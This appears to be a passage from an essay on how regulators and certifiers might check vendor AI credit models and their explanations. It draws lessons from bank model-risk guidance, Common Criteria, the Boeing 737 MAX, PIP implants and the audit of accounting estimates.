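In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still treats it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data, validate the model and monitor its results. It also mentions "interpretability measures" as a practical way to assess some models, but gives no test of whether those measures are correct. The guidance has little force, because supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It also excludes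 generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that reads loan applications. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for bank examiners that does cover such models. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, is less accommodating. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI models at all federally regulated financial institutions. Some respondents to the consultation asked what to do about vendors that would not share enough documentation, but OSFI made no exception for such vendors. Each institution has to obtain adequate documentation, and should have controls to assess whether the vendor's product "is producing an appropriate response". An institution may still approve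 a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating safeguards or can justify the use. It could therefore record that nobody has confirmed the vendor's explanation, and limit the model to small loans.

Other regulators disagree about how much a bank must understand. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), Japanese regulators accept in their guidance that a bank may have to validate a vendor model using the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must fully understand a third-party model before considering it fit for purpose. Few neural networks would meet that condition if supervisors applied it literally. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on third-party models.

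Evidence on how well these arrangements work is thin, but two episodes show how errors get through. In March and April 2022, a coding error at the credit bureau Equifax corrupted some of the data behind its credit scores for about three weeks. Equifax reported that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. Lenders could not have discovered the error in time from their own repayment records, because borrowers take months or years to default. *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes a slower failure, in which models fitted to older American mortgages underestimated later defaults. Lenders who planned to sell their loans had less reason to collect information that the models did not record. The models had fitted the earlier loans well, and only the later defaults showed that the relationship between the recorded information and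 default had changed.

### Repeating the developer's tests

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, is more specific about what an outsider must repeat. The developer lists the product's security functions and supplies design documents, test plans and results. An approved laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work.

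The standard defines seven packages of requirements, from EAL1 to EAL7. From EAL2 to EAL6, the laboratory reruns a sample of the developer's tests and adds tests of its own. At EAL7, it reruns all the developer's tests. The laboratory also looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit and tries to exploit them.

The new tests can reveal faults that the developer never looked for. The lender's certifier would also need new tests, because rerunning SHAP would only give the same misleading zero.

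But new tests find only the kinds of fault that someone thinks to test for. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) exposed a flaw in a certified software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA encryption, whose security depends on two large, unpredictable prime numbers. The primes it produced all had the form

$$p = kM + (65537^{a} \bmod M)$$

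where $M$ is a fixed product of small primes and only $k$ and $a$ vary. The keys encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so a functional test would have passed. However, the pattern left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one for some common key lengths. The researchers found the pattern by studying large numbers of keys, without seeing the library's code. The flaw had been in products since at least 2012, and in 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of it.

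In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab reported another flaw in Infineon's products, which let an attacker with physical access extract a secret key. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The evaluating laboratories had expert staff, the developer's documents and the product itself, which is more than most certifiers of AI models can expect. Others could confirm the flaws once researchers had found them. Anyone can check whether a public key has Infineon's pattern, but no comparable check exists for a disputed account of what happens inside a neural network.

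To make results more comparable, the scheme's participating countries had already limited mutual recognition in 2014, mainly to evaluations up to EAL2 and those that follow a collaborative protection profile. Such a profile sets common requirements and test activities for one type of product. A similar profile for credit models could specify which inputs to change, how many applications to test and what counts as a failure.

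### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allows some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. It does this because it does not have enough staff to check everything itself and because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. While this system was in place, no passenger died in an accident on a large American airline from February 2009 to April 2018.

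Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS was an addition to an existing system and could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found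 that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. In 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The FAA could have tested the assumption with pilots it chose itself, but it would first have needed to know how much depended on that assumption.

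In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. In 2022, a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, had to decide whether the families of the 346 people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes had rights under a law on crime victims. He found that those people would not have died if Boeing had not conspired to defraud the FAA. Earlier that year, a jury had acquitted the only pilot charged.

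Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain decisions about critical systems until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Even an honest developer could similarly mislead the lender's certifier if the people who know about a change to the credit model don't talk to the certifier. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. Under that rule, any conclusion that relied on the 0.6-degree limit would have expired when Boeing raised the limit. A certificate for version 3.0 would likewise expire when the lender installed version 3.1.

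### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) falsified its evidence. Its files described implants filled with an approved medical silicone, but it filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined the design file.

According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh, the National Health Service's medical director, concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants. A French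 court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

The documents could have been flawless, because the deception was about what the implants contained. Either of two simple checks might have exposed it. A laboratory could have analysed the gel from a few implants taken off the production line, or an auditor could have compared purchases with output. If a company makes 10,000 implants of 300 grams each, it needs three tonnes of gel, so it would have to explain invoices for only one tonne of the approved kind.

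In *Schmitt*, the court held that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU rules now require notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test a sample of the devices during it, in addition to sampling technical files.

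As an equivalent precaution, a certifier of credit models could copy the model from the lender's live system without notice and compare its fingerprint with that of the file the developer submitted. This would reveal a substituted model, but it would not show whether the explanation of the submitted model was correct.

### Auditing estimates

Some figures in company accounts have no true value that anyone can observe when the auditor signs. A bank, for example, must estimate how much it will lose on loans that customers are still repaying. ISA 540 (Revised), the IAASB's standard on auditing such estimates, gives the auditor three ways to get evidence:

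- examine how management made the estimate, including its method, assumptions and data
- develop an independent figure or range and compare management's figure with it
- use events that occur before the date of the audit report, such as a large borrower's bankruptcy

The auditor must also compare earlier estimates with what actually happened. Repeated differences in the same direction suggest bias, but a single difference does not prove that an estimate was unreasonable, because the outcome may have depended on facts nobody could have known at the time.

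Suppose a bank expects to lose £40 million. The auditor's own work supports a range of £44–52 million, and last year the bank expected to lose £30 million but lost £38 million. The auditor has good reason to ask the bank to raise its estimate by at least £4 million, even without knowing the true figure.

A certifier can imitate only some of these steps when a developer reports a SHAP score of 0.45 for debt:

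| Step | Loan-loss estimate of £40 million | SHAP score of 0.45 for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the method | Check the bank's model, data and assumptions | Check the software, settings and comparison group |
| Build an independent range | £44–52 million | Perhaps 0.31–0.52 under other reasonable settings |
| Use later events | Some borrowers default or repay before the auditor signs | No event reveals the right score |
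| Review past estimates | £30 million expected, £38 million lost | No outcome exists for earlier scores |

The range for the SHAP score is weaker evidence than the auditor's range. The auditor's range is for the amount the bank will eventually lose, so experience can show whether such ranges tend to contain the actual loss. The SHAP range, from 0.31 to 0.52, shows only how much the score depends on the settings, and all the settings could share the same fault.

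Some explanations make predictions that can be tested later. Suppose the lender told 400 refused applicants that they would have got the loan if their debts had been below 40% of their income. Later, 120 of them apply again with debts below that level, and the same version of the model approves 90. The other 30 are a reason to investigate, though their incomes or payment histories may also have changed. Rerunning the original 400 applications with only the debts lowered would test the explanation more clearly and sooner.

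Even a good method for auditing estimates fails if auditors do not challenge management. Carillion, a British construction company, published accounts in March 2017 that relied on estimates of what its contracts would earn. In July it announced an £845 million write-down on those contracts, and in January 2018 it collapsed. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, fined Carillion's auditor, KPMG, £21 million in 2023. The FRC found that KPMG had not effectively scrutinised management's estimates, even where they appeared unreasonable. KPMG had audited the accounts under an earlier version of ISA 540, the international standard on auditing estimates, which already required auditors to review past estimates.

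### How errors came to light

In each of these cases, evidence that the supplier did not control eventually contradicted the supplier's account. This took four months for Carillion, about 20 months for the 737 MAX (from certification to the first crash), and at least five years for Infineon's keys. PIP sold its fraudulent implants for most of a decade. By then people had died or had undergone surgery to remove an implant, so later discovery is a poor substitute for checking before certification. But it does let a field find out which of its checks failed and change them.

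Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

A false explanation of a credit model may never produce a warning. A refused applicant cannot tell it from an accurate one, and the lender's repayment data show only how well the model predicts defaults. If nobody discovers the errors, certifiers cannot learn which methods of checking explanations work.

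The lender's certifier has one advantage over an aviation authority, which is that it can rerun decisions without endangering anyone. A claim about what happens when the postcode changes is therefore at least as easy to check as most claims about aircraft or implants. For claims about a network's internal reasoning, the banks' approach is a more useful precedent. When a bank cannot confirm a vendor's account of a model, it tests what it can and restricts the model's use if too much remains uncertain.

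The choice of assessor may matter as well. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and company accounts, and finds that public bodies tend to do more of the work where risks are severe, claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. Auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, since they want to be chosen again. For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals, and that private auditors handle most other work under public oversight.

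Their study describes who does the auditing but does not measure which arrangements work best. PIP chose and paid its notified body, which fits their concern about leniency, but the FAA is a public body and still lacked crucial information about MCAS. A public certifier of credit models would have the same problem if it relied on the developer to report what had changed.
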